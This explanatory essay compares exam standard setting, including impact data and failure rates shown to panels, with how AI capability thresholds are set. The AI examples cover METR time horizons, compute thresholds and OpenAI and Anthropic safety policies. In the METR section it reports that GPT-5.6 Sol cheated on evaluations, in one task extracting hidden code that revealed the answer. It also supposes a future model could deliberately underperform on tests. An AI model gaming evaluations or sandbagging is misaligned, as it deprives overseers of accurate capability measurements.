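Panelists also need a realistic idea of what the rate should be. *Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011) describes a school district's mathematics test, with some details changed for confidentiality. Local educators estimated what share of the district's students belonged at each of four levels, and the organisers chose cut scores that came close to those shares. These cut scores put no students at the lowest level, which Davis-Becker and Buckendahl thought unlikely to be right. The same educators also classified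 the students in their own classes, and the resulting cut scores put 12% at the lowest level. The two methods calculate cut scores differently, and the educators had less training in the first. Still, people who know their own students well may estimate the overall rate poorly.

### Keeping the standard independent of the pass rate

The main objection in principle is that a pass mark should be criterion-referenced, meaning that it represents what a job or course requires, however many people meet it. Fabrey and colleagues explain that a norm-referenced pass mark would make certification depend on who else took the exam at the same time, instead of on whether the candidate could practise safely.

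They accept the principle but doubt that anyone can apply it strictly. They think standard setting is rarely free of any consideration of how many people pass, and that this consideration sometimes improves the pass mark. They find it ironic that many credentialing programmes defend a criterion-referenced standard mainly by pointing to its pass rate.

One reply is that looking at a pass rate differs from fixing one in advance. According to the International Association of Forensic Nurses' *Performance standards and the standard setting process* (2021), panelists examine the consequences of their decision but have no target pass rate. Programmes can also carry a pass mark over to later versions of an exam by equating, a statistical adjustment for differences in difficulty. Later candidates then face the same standard and don't compete for a fixed number of passes.

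The group whose results the panel sees can have a lasting influence on the standard. Fabrey and colleagues note that the first candidates for a new certification are often more experienced and able than later ones. Suppose the first group's scores have a mean of 82 and a standard deviation of 10. A cut score of 70 would fail 12% of them, which the panel might find acceptable. If later groups average 75, the same cut score would fail 31%. A panel that raised the cut score because 12% seemed too low would fail even more of the later candidates. Organisers could reduce this risk by telling panelists who took the test and how later groups are likely to differ.

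### Knowing the consequences

Judkins and Gaertner claim that panelists have a right to know the impact of their recommendations. This is an argument about responsibility, so it doesn't depend on whether the information improves the cut score. It is strongest when the cut score decides whether someone can graduate or work. It is weaker for NAEP, because federal law forbids the programme from reporting results for individual students or schools, according to the *Achievement Levels Procedures Manual* (2020) of the National Assessment Governing Board, which adopts NAEP's cut scores. Those scores affect how the public judges American education, but they don't fail any particular pupil.

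Some panelists, however, have a personal interest in the consequences. In the school district that Davis-Becker and Buckendahl describe, the test results would reflect on the educators who set the cut scores. This may have given them a motive to lower the cut score for proficiency, and the Angoff method allowed them to do so. Fabrey and colleagues have a similar concern about educators on credentialing panels, particularly when others use pass rates to judge their teaching. They also warn that some practitioners may want to set the cut score too high. Panelists with such interests can guess the effect of a cut score without impact data, but the data show them how far they would need to move it.

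Even if panelists have a right to know the consequences of the cut score, that also doesn't mean they have a right to change it after learning them. Organisers can tell panelists the failure rate after the last vote and pass the panelists' comments to the board.

### Anchoring and agreement

Another objection is that the failure rate becomes an anchor, a figure that pulls people's judgments towards it even when they have good reason to disregard it. The National Assessment Governing Board tries to prevent anchoring on other figures. It advises organisers to report each grade's results on a different scale, so that panelists can't adjust their cut scores to match another grade's. When a panel is replacing existing NAEP levels, staff present the old cut scores at the start and explain why those scores should not influence the new ones.

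The board nevertheless requires impact data. To limit their influence, it relies on training panelists to give priority to their shared understanding of the written performance descriptions. HumRRO (2018), a research organisation that advises on testing, recommends that panelists make a private final judgment after discussing impact data. That limits pressure from colleagues, but it can't remove the influence of a figure everyone has seen. The before-and-after studies don't show how strong this influence is, because they lacked comparison groups.

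Sources also differ on how to interpret agreement among panelists who have seen the data. Ricker writes that the Angoff method needs high agreement to be credible, but that if data and discussion produced the agreement, the ratings may no longer express what panelists believe about examinees. HumRRO considers such agreement a benefit, because discussion and impact data help panelists reach a shared understanding of the required level. The National Assessment Governing Board likewise treats a fall in the variation among panelists' cut scores from round to round as a sign that the procedure worked.

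A fall in variation could mean that panelists have come to understand the performance descriptions in the same way, or that they have all moved towards a cut score with a comfortable failure rate. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl's criteria for evaluating a standard-setting study can fail to distinguish the two. Three of the 15 criteria are whether panelists received data such as impact or item difficulty, whether they broadly agreed, and whether the cut scores classify examinees reasonably. A panel that lowered its cut score until the failure rate looked reasonable would do well on all three. But the failure rate would no longer be an independent check on the panel's work, as it is when the figure is withheld.

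Agreement among panelists can also limit how far the board can adjust their cut score. Fabrey and colleagues suggest that a board may use the standard error of the panel's cut score to justify an adjustment. In the earlier invented example with five panelists, a board that allowed adjustments of up to two standard errors could have moved the cut score by four points after Round 1, by two after Round 2 and by only 1.2 after the panelists saw the failure rate. If seeing the failure rate made the panelists agree more, the board would have less room to adjust their recommendation, even though nobody had learned more about what a borderline candidate can do.

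### Two reasons for revising a cut score

Suppose two panelists are setting a cut score on a 100-item test. Each starts at 70, learns that this would fail 42% of examinees, and moves to 65.

The first panelist rereads the items and finds that, for 20 of them, they had mistakenly imagined a typical candidate instead of a borderline one. The panelist lowers each of those ratings by 25 percentage points, which takes five marks off the total. The second panelist finds nothing wrong with the ratings but considers it unacceptable to fail 42% of candidates when the profession is short of staff. This panelist therefore lowers all 100 ratings by five percentage points.

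The first panelist corrected a prediction, while the second made a policy judgment. That judgment may be reasonable, but expertise in the subject doesn't give a panelist special authority to make it. The final score of 65 doesn't show which of these happened.

The pattern of changes across items is an unreliable clue, because the second panelist could have taken all five marks from the items that seemed most doubtful. In a Bookmark meeting there is no such pattern, since the panelist moves only one marker.

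Written reasons would show more, especially if panelists had to explain each change as they made it. A panelist might write that one of the wrong answers would tempt weaker candidates. Someone else could check that explanation against the item and the examinees' answers, and the explanation could be correct even if it wasn't the panelist's real motive. If a panelist instead wrote that too many nurses would fail, the board would know that this part of the recommendation was a policy judgment, which it could accept or reject.

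But people don't always know what influenced them, and panelists who realise that organisers prefer reasons about items may supply them. So if the forms never mention the failure rate, that is only weak evidence that it had no influence. Organisers could get a clearer answer by asking each panelist for both the score they now expect from a borderline candidate and the cut score they recommend. A panelist who started at 70 and answered 69 and 65 would be reporting a one-mark correction to their estimate and a four-mark policy adjustment.

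### NAEP policy and professional guidance

NAEP's procedure partly separates the two reasons. Its governing board has required panels to see impact data since revising its policy in November 2018. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Discussion of Proposed Revised Policy Statement on NAEP Achievement Level Setting* (2018) describes showing panels these data as an established practice that the previous policy, from 1995, had not spelled out.

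Panelists first see the impact data after Round 2, as numbers and charts. The board calls the data a "reality check" and asks panelists to compare their judgments with how students performed. Panelists then look mainly for mistakes and consider whether to change their cut scores or their understanding of the performance descriptions.

After Round 3, panelists use an interactive tool to try different cut scores and see the percentage of students who would reach each level. They look for results that seem more reasonable but still fit the performance descriptions, then complete a questionnaire about what to recommend to the board. The board can therefore compare those recommendations with the Round 3 cut scores. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of policy considerations, because a panelist may already have lowered a Round 3 cut score for policy reasons.

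American testing programmes also look to the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014). Three professional associations for education research, psychology and educational measurement issue the book jointly, and each reviewed it, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. Its glossary definition of standard setting, which Fabrey and colleagues quote, allows impact data but doesn't call for them. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl cite the 1999 edition, among other sources, to support giving panelists data. The 2014 edition is under revision, and respondents in *Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards* asked for new material on topics including AI and automation.

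Credentialing guidance focuses more on what the board knows. Fabrey and colleagues describe the standards of the National Commission for Certifying Agencies, which accredits certification programmes. The commission suggests that the report on a standard-setting study include information such as the effect on the pass rate and the risks of passing unqualified candidates and failing qualified ones. Fabrey and colleagues say the board should have this information. An organisation can follow that advice whether or not it shows the panel the failure rate.

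### Four ways to handle the failure rate

The Center for Assessment's question about comparison data, how much they should influence panelists, also helps in choosing when to show a failure rate.

| Who sees the failure rate, and when | Examples | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel, before or just after Round 1 | Korea's medical panel, the school district | Panelists have the most time to find mistakes | Little or no record of their judgments without the figure |
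| The panel, before the last round | NAEP, South Carolina | An earlier cut score is available for comparison, and panelists can still revise | The last revision may mix corrections with policy judgments |
| The panel, after the last round, with a question about changes | Oklahoma, Maryland, and NAEP as a second step | Panelists' votes and their reactions to the result stay separate | Panelists can't correct a mistake unless organisers reopen the vote |
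| The adopting board only | Margolis and Clauser's medical panels come closest | The panel's judgments are free of the figure's influence | The board may see a problem that it lacks the expertise to correct |

Showing the failure rate early suits a programme that wants panelists to help make the policy decision. In the school district, educators saw the percentage of students at each level and item difficulty data after the first of two Angoff rounds. They could act on both, but the organisers couldn't tell which information had caused a change. The National Assessment Governing Board avoids this problem by giving panelists each type of feedback separately, with instructions on how to use it.

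**Showing the failure rate before the last round** gives organisers a cut score the panel set without seeing it, but this helps the board only if organisers report both that score and the final one. Written reasons from panelists would be particularly useful here. In South Carolina, they might have shown officials whether panelists moved their bookmarks because of the table leaders' arguments about the items or because they thought too many children would be held back.

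**Asking panelists after the last round** works best if the question is specific. Oklahoma's general question about the share of students at each level drew ambiguous answers, but NAEP's questionnaire asks about particular cut scores and the percentages that go with them. Organisers should also decide beforehand what would justify another vote, such as several panelists naming the same misjudged items. With such a rule, asking afterwards keeps most of the failure rate's value for finding mistakes without letting it influence the original votes.

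**Giving the failure rate only to the board** separates expert judgment from policy most clearly. NBCRNA, which certifies nurse anesthetists in the United States, lets its governing body review and adjust the panel's recommended score. It is only a partial example because it also used Hofstee's method, in which panelists answer questions about failure rates.

Fabrey and colleagues describe a disagreement over how involved a board should be in standard setting. Some specialists want to keep board members at a distance so that they don't influence an independent panel. Others want them fully involved because they will have to defend the pass mark. Either way, board members who don't know the subject can't tell which items the panel misjudged. If they see an implausible failure rate, they can change the cut score without knowing what went wrong, or send the ratings back to the panel with their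 reasons.

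## What impact data would consist of for an AI threshold

A capability threshold has consequences for the AI systems above it, unlike a cut score on an exam, which has consequences for the people below it. A developer whose model crosses a threshold may have to protect the model better against theft, limit who can use it or report to a regulator. Some thresholds rely on a proxy for ability, such as the computing power used in training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set one threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

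The nearest equivalent of a failure rate would be the share of existing models above a proposed line. That percentage would mean little, because few models are near the line and the total depends on how many old ones the organisers count. If three of four recent models are above the line, the share is 75%. Adding ten older models below the line cuts it to 21%. Panelists would learn more from a list of the models above the line, those below it and those too close to the line to classify. They would also see whose products the threshold affects, which a failure rate does not show.

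### A line at 8 hours and a line at 24

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, publishes figures from which organisers could build such a list. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

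P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a skilled person time t, h is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which P is 50%), and β sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. The curve closely resembles the Rasch model, with task length in place of item difficulty.

A panel would have to choose a success rate as well as a number of hours, just as a Bookmark panel works with a criterion of 0.50 or 0.67. If P is 80%, the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1. METR puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but its 80% horizon is about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The model is therefore above an 8-hour threshold at a 50% success rate but below it at 80%.

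Suppose a panel proposes that safeguards begin at a 50% horizon of 8 hours, then considers 24 hours instead. In the table, a model is above or below a threshold only if METR's whole 95% confidence interval is on that side. Otherwise it is too close to call, and the brackets show which side the estimate is on.

| Model | Estimate | Interval | Line at 8 hours | Line at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
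| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours (320 minutes) | 2.8 to 12.2 hours (170 to 729 minutes) | Too close to call (below) | Below |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Too close to call (above) | Too close to call (below) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | Above | Too close to call |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Too close to call (above) | Too close to call (below) |
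| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above | Too close to call (above) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | – | Estimate above | Estimate above |

Under METR's standard scoring, which counts cheating as failure, Mythos Preview is the only model clearly above 8 hours, and the low end of its interval is only half an hour above that line. None of the four models is clearly below it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, would be clearly below, since METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. With the line at 24 hours, Opus 4.5 is clearly below and no model is clearly above. A panel that saw only the estimates would think raising the line made a bigger difference, because the number of models above it would fall from three to possibly none.

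The three rows for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, come from the same evaluation. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate is 11.3 hours, below the 24-hour line, if attempts that involve cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Discarding them also leaves no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. An exam board can disqualify a candidate who cheats, but a threshold panel still has to know what the model can do. A model that finds an exploit has shown some ability, though not the one the task was designed to measure.

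The figures for different models aren't strictly comparable either. The one for Opus 4.5 dates from January 2026, when METR (2026) introduced the set of tasks used here. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Reducing Opus 4.5's figures by the full 20% would give an estimate of 4.3 hours and an interval that still reaches 9.7 hours, so the model would keep its place in the table.

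The 24-hour line is also beyond the range of the test. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. Similarly, an exam with too few hard questions can't separate its best candidates.

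METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results that November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is above both lines. The figure is third-hand, and a panel would need the interval before it could call the model clearly above 24 hours.

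### How models differ from examinees

Errors in individual scores partly cancel out in a failure rate, because some examinees wrongly pass and others wrongly fail, but in a list of four models every error shows up as a misplaced model, and some errors shift all the models together. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. A systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true horizons were lower by that factor, the bottom of Mythos Preview's interval would drop from 8.5 to 3.7 hours, and the model would become too close to call. Allowing for failed human attempts would instead raise horizons by 28% to 47%, bringing Opus 4.5 to between 6.8 and 7.8 hours, just short of the lower line.

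The people who sit a licensing exam will probably be much the same next year as this year, but AI models are not a sample from a stable population. Developers build each model to outdo the last, several models may be versions of one system, and METR chooses which to test. METR tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and it tells readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models. When it moved to its January 2026 tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

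The list also goes out of date within months. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that by November 2026 those two models led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Neither is in the table. A panel that drew up its list in July and published a threshold in November would not have considered either of them.

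Exam candidates all work under the same conditions, while a model's score depends on its tools and on how hard the testers try. METR chooses the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, and caps the time and the amount of text the model can use. It also believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the UK's AI Security Institute stresses that its own hacking tests show only a minimum of what models can do. Solving long tasks honestly therefore shows that a model is capable of them, but a model may fall below the line because nobody found the right tools for it.

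Changing the tasks can change the whole list. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. On those tasks the agents fall short of the 8-hour line. Naam calculates that at 80% success they manage tasks of about 16 minutes, and that estimates based on METR's scale are 33 times longer. Part of that difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster.

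Tasks that call for judgment would produce yet another list. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included one such task, in which models designed new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A threshold stated in hours is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the tasks.

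Even on a single set of tasks, hours are an uneven scale of difficulty, like page numbers in a Bookmark booklet. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the AIs. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a threshold from 3 to 30 minutes would therefore require much less extra ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

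Impact data may be missing some of the strongest models because their developers haven't released them. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and saw results for three unreleased models that were better than any the public had seen. Their training runs had finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Leaving such models out also affects the measured trend. Anthropic had reported that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, while METR's figure was 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure was higher because it included the unreleased models.

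A panel would need the developers' cooperation to get such results. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that outside testers have access only if the companies allow it, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report. Exam organisers don't have this problem because they hold every candidate's score.

Developers can also change their behaviour in response to a threshold. Today they want high scores, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing to beat each other's time horizons. If a high score brought burdensome duties, some developers would have a reason to stay just below the threshold, and they could do so by stopping training early or having the model tested with weaker tools. A future model could also, in principle, recognise a test and deliberately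 do badly, since METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation itself. Exam organisers rarely have to worry about candidates hiding what they know, because an examinee near the cut wants to score above it.

### What a forecast adds

An exam's failure rate also serves as a rough forecast, because the next candidates will probably resemble the last. A list of models shows only which ones are above the line today. To estimate when others will cross, a panel needs a trend as well. If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, the wait is:

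months until crossing = doubling time × log₂(line / current horizon)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024. Newer estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. The next table starts from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and shows when the leading model would reach each line.

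| Line | Doublings needed | If horizons double every 4 months | If horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| 48 hours | 2 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
| 96 hours | 3 | February 2027 | November 2027 |

A panel can see from dates like these how long a higher threshold would delay the new duties. Raising it from 8 to 24 hours would give the leading developer a little over six more months, since the increase takes about 1.6 doublings at four months each. The list makes the same change look like a lasting exemption for several named models and their successors.

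Crossing dates are also less sensitive to measurement error than the list is. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A 2.3-fold error in the horizons would be enough to take Mythos Preview out of the "above" group, but it would shift crossing dates by only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace. Uncertainty about the pace matters more for distant lines than for near ones. In the table, the two columns are three months apart at 24 hours and nine months apart at 96 hours.

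Evaluators already use trends in this way. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models partly because its horizon was in line with the trend. But forecasts of AI ability go out of date too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Less than two months later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. The AI Security Institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest hacking test, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts.

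Naam makes the opposite complaint, that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research and that the gap is growing. Both complaints can be right, since the forecasts concern tests with checkable answers and Naam is writing about messier work. A panel could ask for separate estimates of when AI will cross a threshold on each kind of task. Organisers could give the panel an early and a late date for every proposed threshold, and update them whenever testers publish new results.

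## AI thresholds set with existing models in view

Governments have mostly set AI thresholds in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers have defined theirs as dangerous abilities, which they test their own models for. Both groups could often find out which existing models were above a proposed threshold. There is fairly good evidence of what they could have known, but much less evidence of whether it affected the thresholds they set.

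### Compute thresholds and the models above them

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Negotiators agreed the Act in December 2023, and it became law in 2024. By the time of the agreement, developers had already announced four models that the research organisation Epoch AI has since estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more: GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25), GPT-4 Turbo (2.2 × 10^25), Inflection-2 (1.0 × 10^25) and Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0 × 10^25). Google had announced Gemini only days earlier.

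In a question-and-answer page that month, the European Commission defended the threshold partly by saying that it captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Gemini. Officials therefore knew roughly which models were above the threshold, but this doesn't show that the negotiators would have chosen another number if different models had been above it.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold, requiring developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. By Epoch's estimates, no public model was close. GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that amount, and Gemini Ultra, which Google announced five weeks later, had used about half. The threshold therefore affected no known model at first. The order contains no reason for the figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

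California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same figure of 10^26, but a few models had passed it by then. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number at two in April 2025. Epoch's list from the middle of that year also has two models with estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anthropic didn't release Opus 4 until May, so at least one of the models counted in April had no estimate above 10^26 on the later list. Epoch also calls its figure for Opus 4 speculative, and its range for that model extends well below 10^26.

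| Date | Models at or above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, from Epoch's later estimates | 4 | 0 |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Mid-2025 | 33, with 22 more that Epoch couldn't rule out | 2, one of them speculative |
| End of 2028, Kumar and Manning's forecast | 165 (90% interval 103 to 306) | 81 (90% interval 45 to 148) |

Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Another ten are speculative, and eight of those have no figure. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch often infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. It tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. In the seven examples Epoch publishes, the method gave estimates above 10^25 FLOP for two models that had used less.

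Inflection-2.5 is on the list because of an assumption. Its developer said it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, just under the threshold. Epoch assumed that the model had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which performs worse, and so put it at exactly 10^25. A regulator has better information than Epoch if developers must report their compute, but the people who drafted these rules didn't yet have such reports.

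### Why the counts grow

Kumar and Manning's forecast starts from the total compute used for AI worldwide, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 30% to 40% of it to training models for release and divide that among models of different sizes, using the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In those years, each tenfold size band used roughly 8 to 12.6 times as much total compute as the band below it. Because each model in the higher band used about ten times as much compute, the higher band contained 0.8 to 1.26 times as many models, or about the same number. As the largest models grow, more of these bands lie above a fixed threshold, so the forecast number of new models above it rises each year.

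The forecast's data cover only notable models, so its median counts are probably too low, especially for models far smaller than the largest. The counts also differ from the number of models that a law would cover. Some models will never be available in the EU or the United States, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose AI under the EU Act, but companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own.

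A threshold can instead move with the largest training run. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. Such a threshold resembles a norm-referenced pass mark, because a model's status depends on what other developers have trained. It would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but a model could fall below the threshold without becoming any safer.

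Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own forecast that regulators who use compute thresholds must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising them. The EU's AI Office can raise or lower its threshold. If it does, it will know far more about which models are affected than the negotiators did in 2023.

### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, sorts dangerous abilities into levels (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

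A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

In February 2026 OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It later put GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which it had not yet released. On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that no earlier model had reached that level.

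The wording of the Critical threshold was the same in August and September, so OpenAI did not redefine the level between its first warning and its final decision. But the threshold includes no test score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found new flaws in a protected browser and a protected operating system and combined them into working attacks.

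Someone still had to decide whether this was enough evidence about "many" systems. OpenAI published a description and a verdict, but nothing like a cut score to connect them. Outsiders can't tell whether the company decided what evidence would be enough before or after it saw Astra's results.

The verdict set OpenAI back by delaying parts of Astra's development and release and initially limiting the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers. OpenAI knew that its own flagship model was near the threshold, but it still said that the model had crossed it. This is only one case, and the model's abilities were unusually hard to dispute.

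### Anthropic's weapons thresholds and policy revisions

Anthropic has changed its thresholds more often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

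The policy suggests judging what a team would "otherwise" need by imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline keeps the threshold from rising as newer models become ordinary tools. If each new model were compared with last year's, it might seem to add only a little.

The table lists the main changes since the first version, from September 2023. ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards against misuse and theft.

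| Version | Main change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Fixed tests give way to a general argument that a model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold covers help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | To clarify when a model needs more than ASL-3 |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The weapons threat comes mainly from many users with unguarded access, rather than from theft |
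| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry | If one developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for CB-2 | To match the threat of concern more closely |
| 3.4, July 2026 | New wording for the threshold on automated AI research | To settle whether a steady or slowing pace of progress could count |

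Several of these changes were made close in time to a decision about a particular model. Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It changed what the safeguards had to achieve, not the ability that would trigger them. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 even though it was unsure whether the model had reached the threshold.

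The new wording for CB-2 took effect on May 26, 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company documents, says the older wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model can help such a team without being able to replace a world-leading specialist, so the new condition looks harder to meet. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic called the change a clarification, not a substantive revision, but Anthropic (2026) says in its own changelog that it "revises" the threshold.

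About two weeks later, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That sounds closer to the older wording, but Mythos 5 may not have crossed the older line, which also depended on the team's resources and the kind of weapon. The practical difference was smaller than the labels suggest, because Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds.

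When Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either, an outside critique, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, objected that the finding relied heavily on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. A typical school-test panel has far more members, and these experts were judging something much harder to observe than a pupil's reading.

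The July revision concerned the threshold for AI research, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic had been asked about a case in which the overall pace stayed constant or slowed but was still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". If the later estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 are comparable with the doubling, Anthropic settled the definition only months before it came close to the threshold.

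Anthropic did not mention the results of any upcoming model in its stated reasons for these revisions. The dates can't show whether such results played a part, because Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 while releasing models every few months. Some revisions would have fallen close to a release by chance.

### Critics of the rewritten policy

Critics objected to Anthropic's wording well before 2026. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion of the policy's October 2024 version, a critic complained that Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Opus had treated the old ASL-3 threshold as only a "yellow line", or early warning. Someone, apparently from Anthropic, replied that this was a difference in terminology. The dispute would have been easier to settle if the policy had given separate scores for the warning and the threshold.

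The February 2026 rewrite drew much stronger criticism. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automated AI research. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

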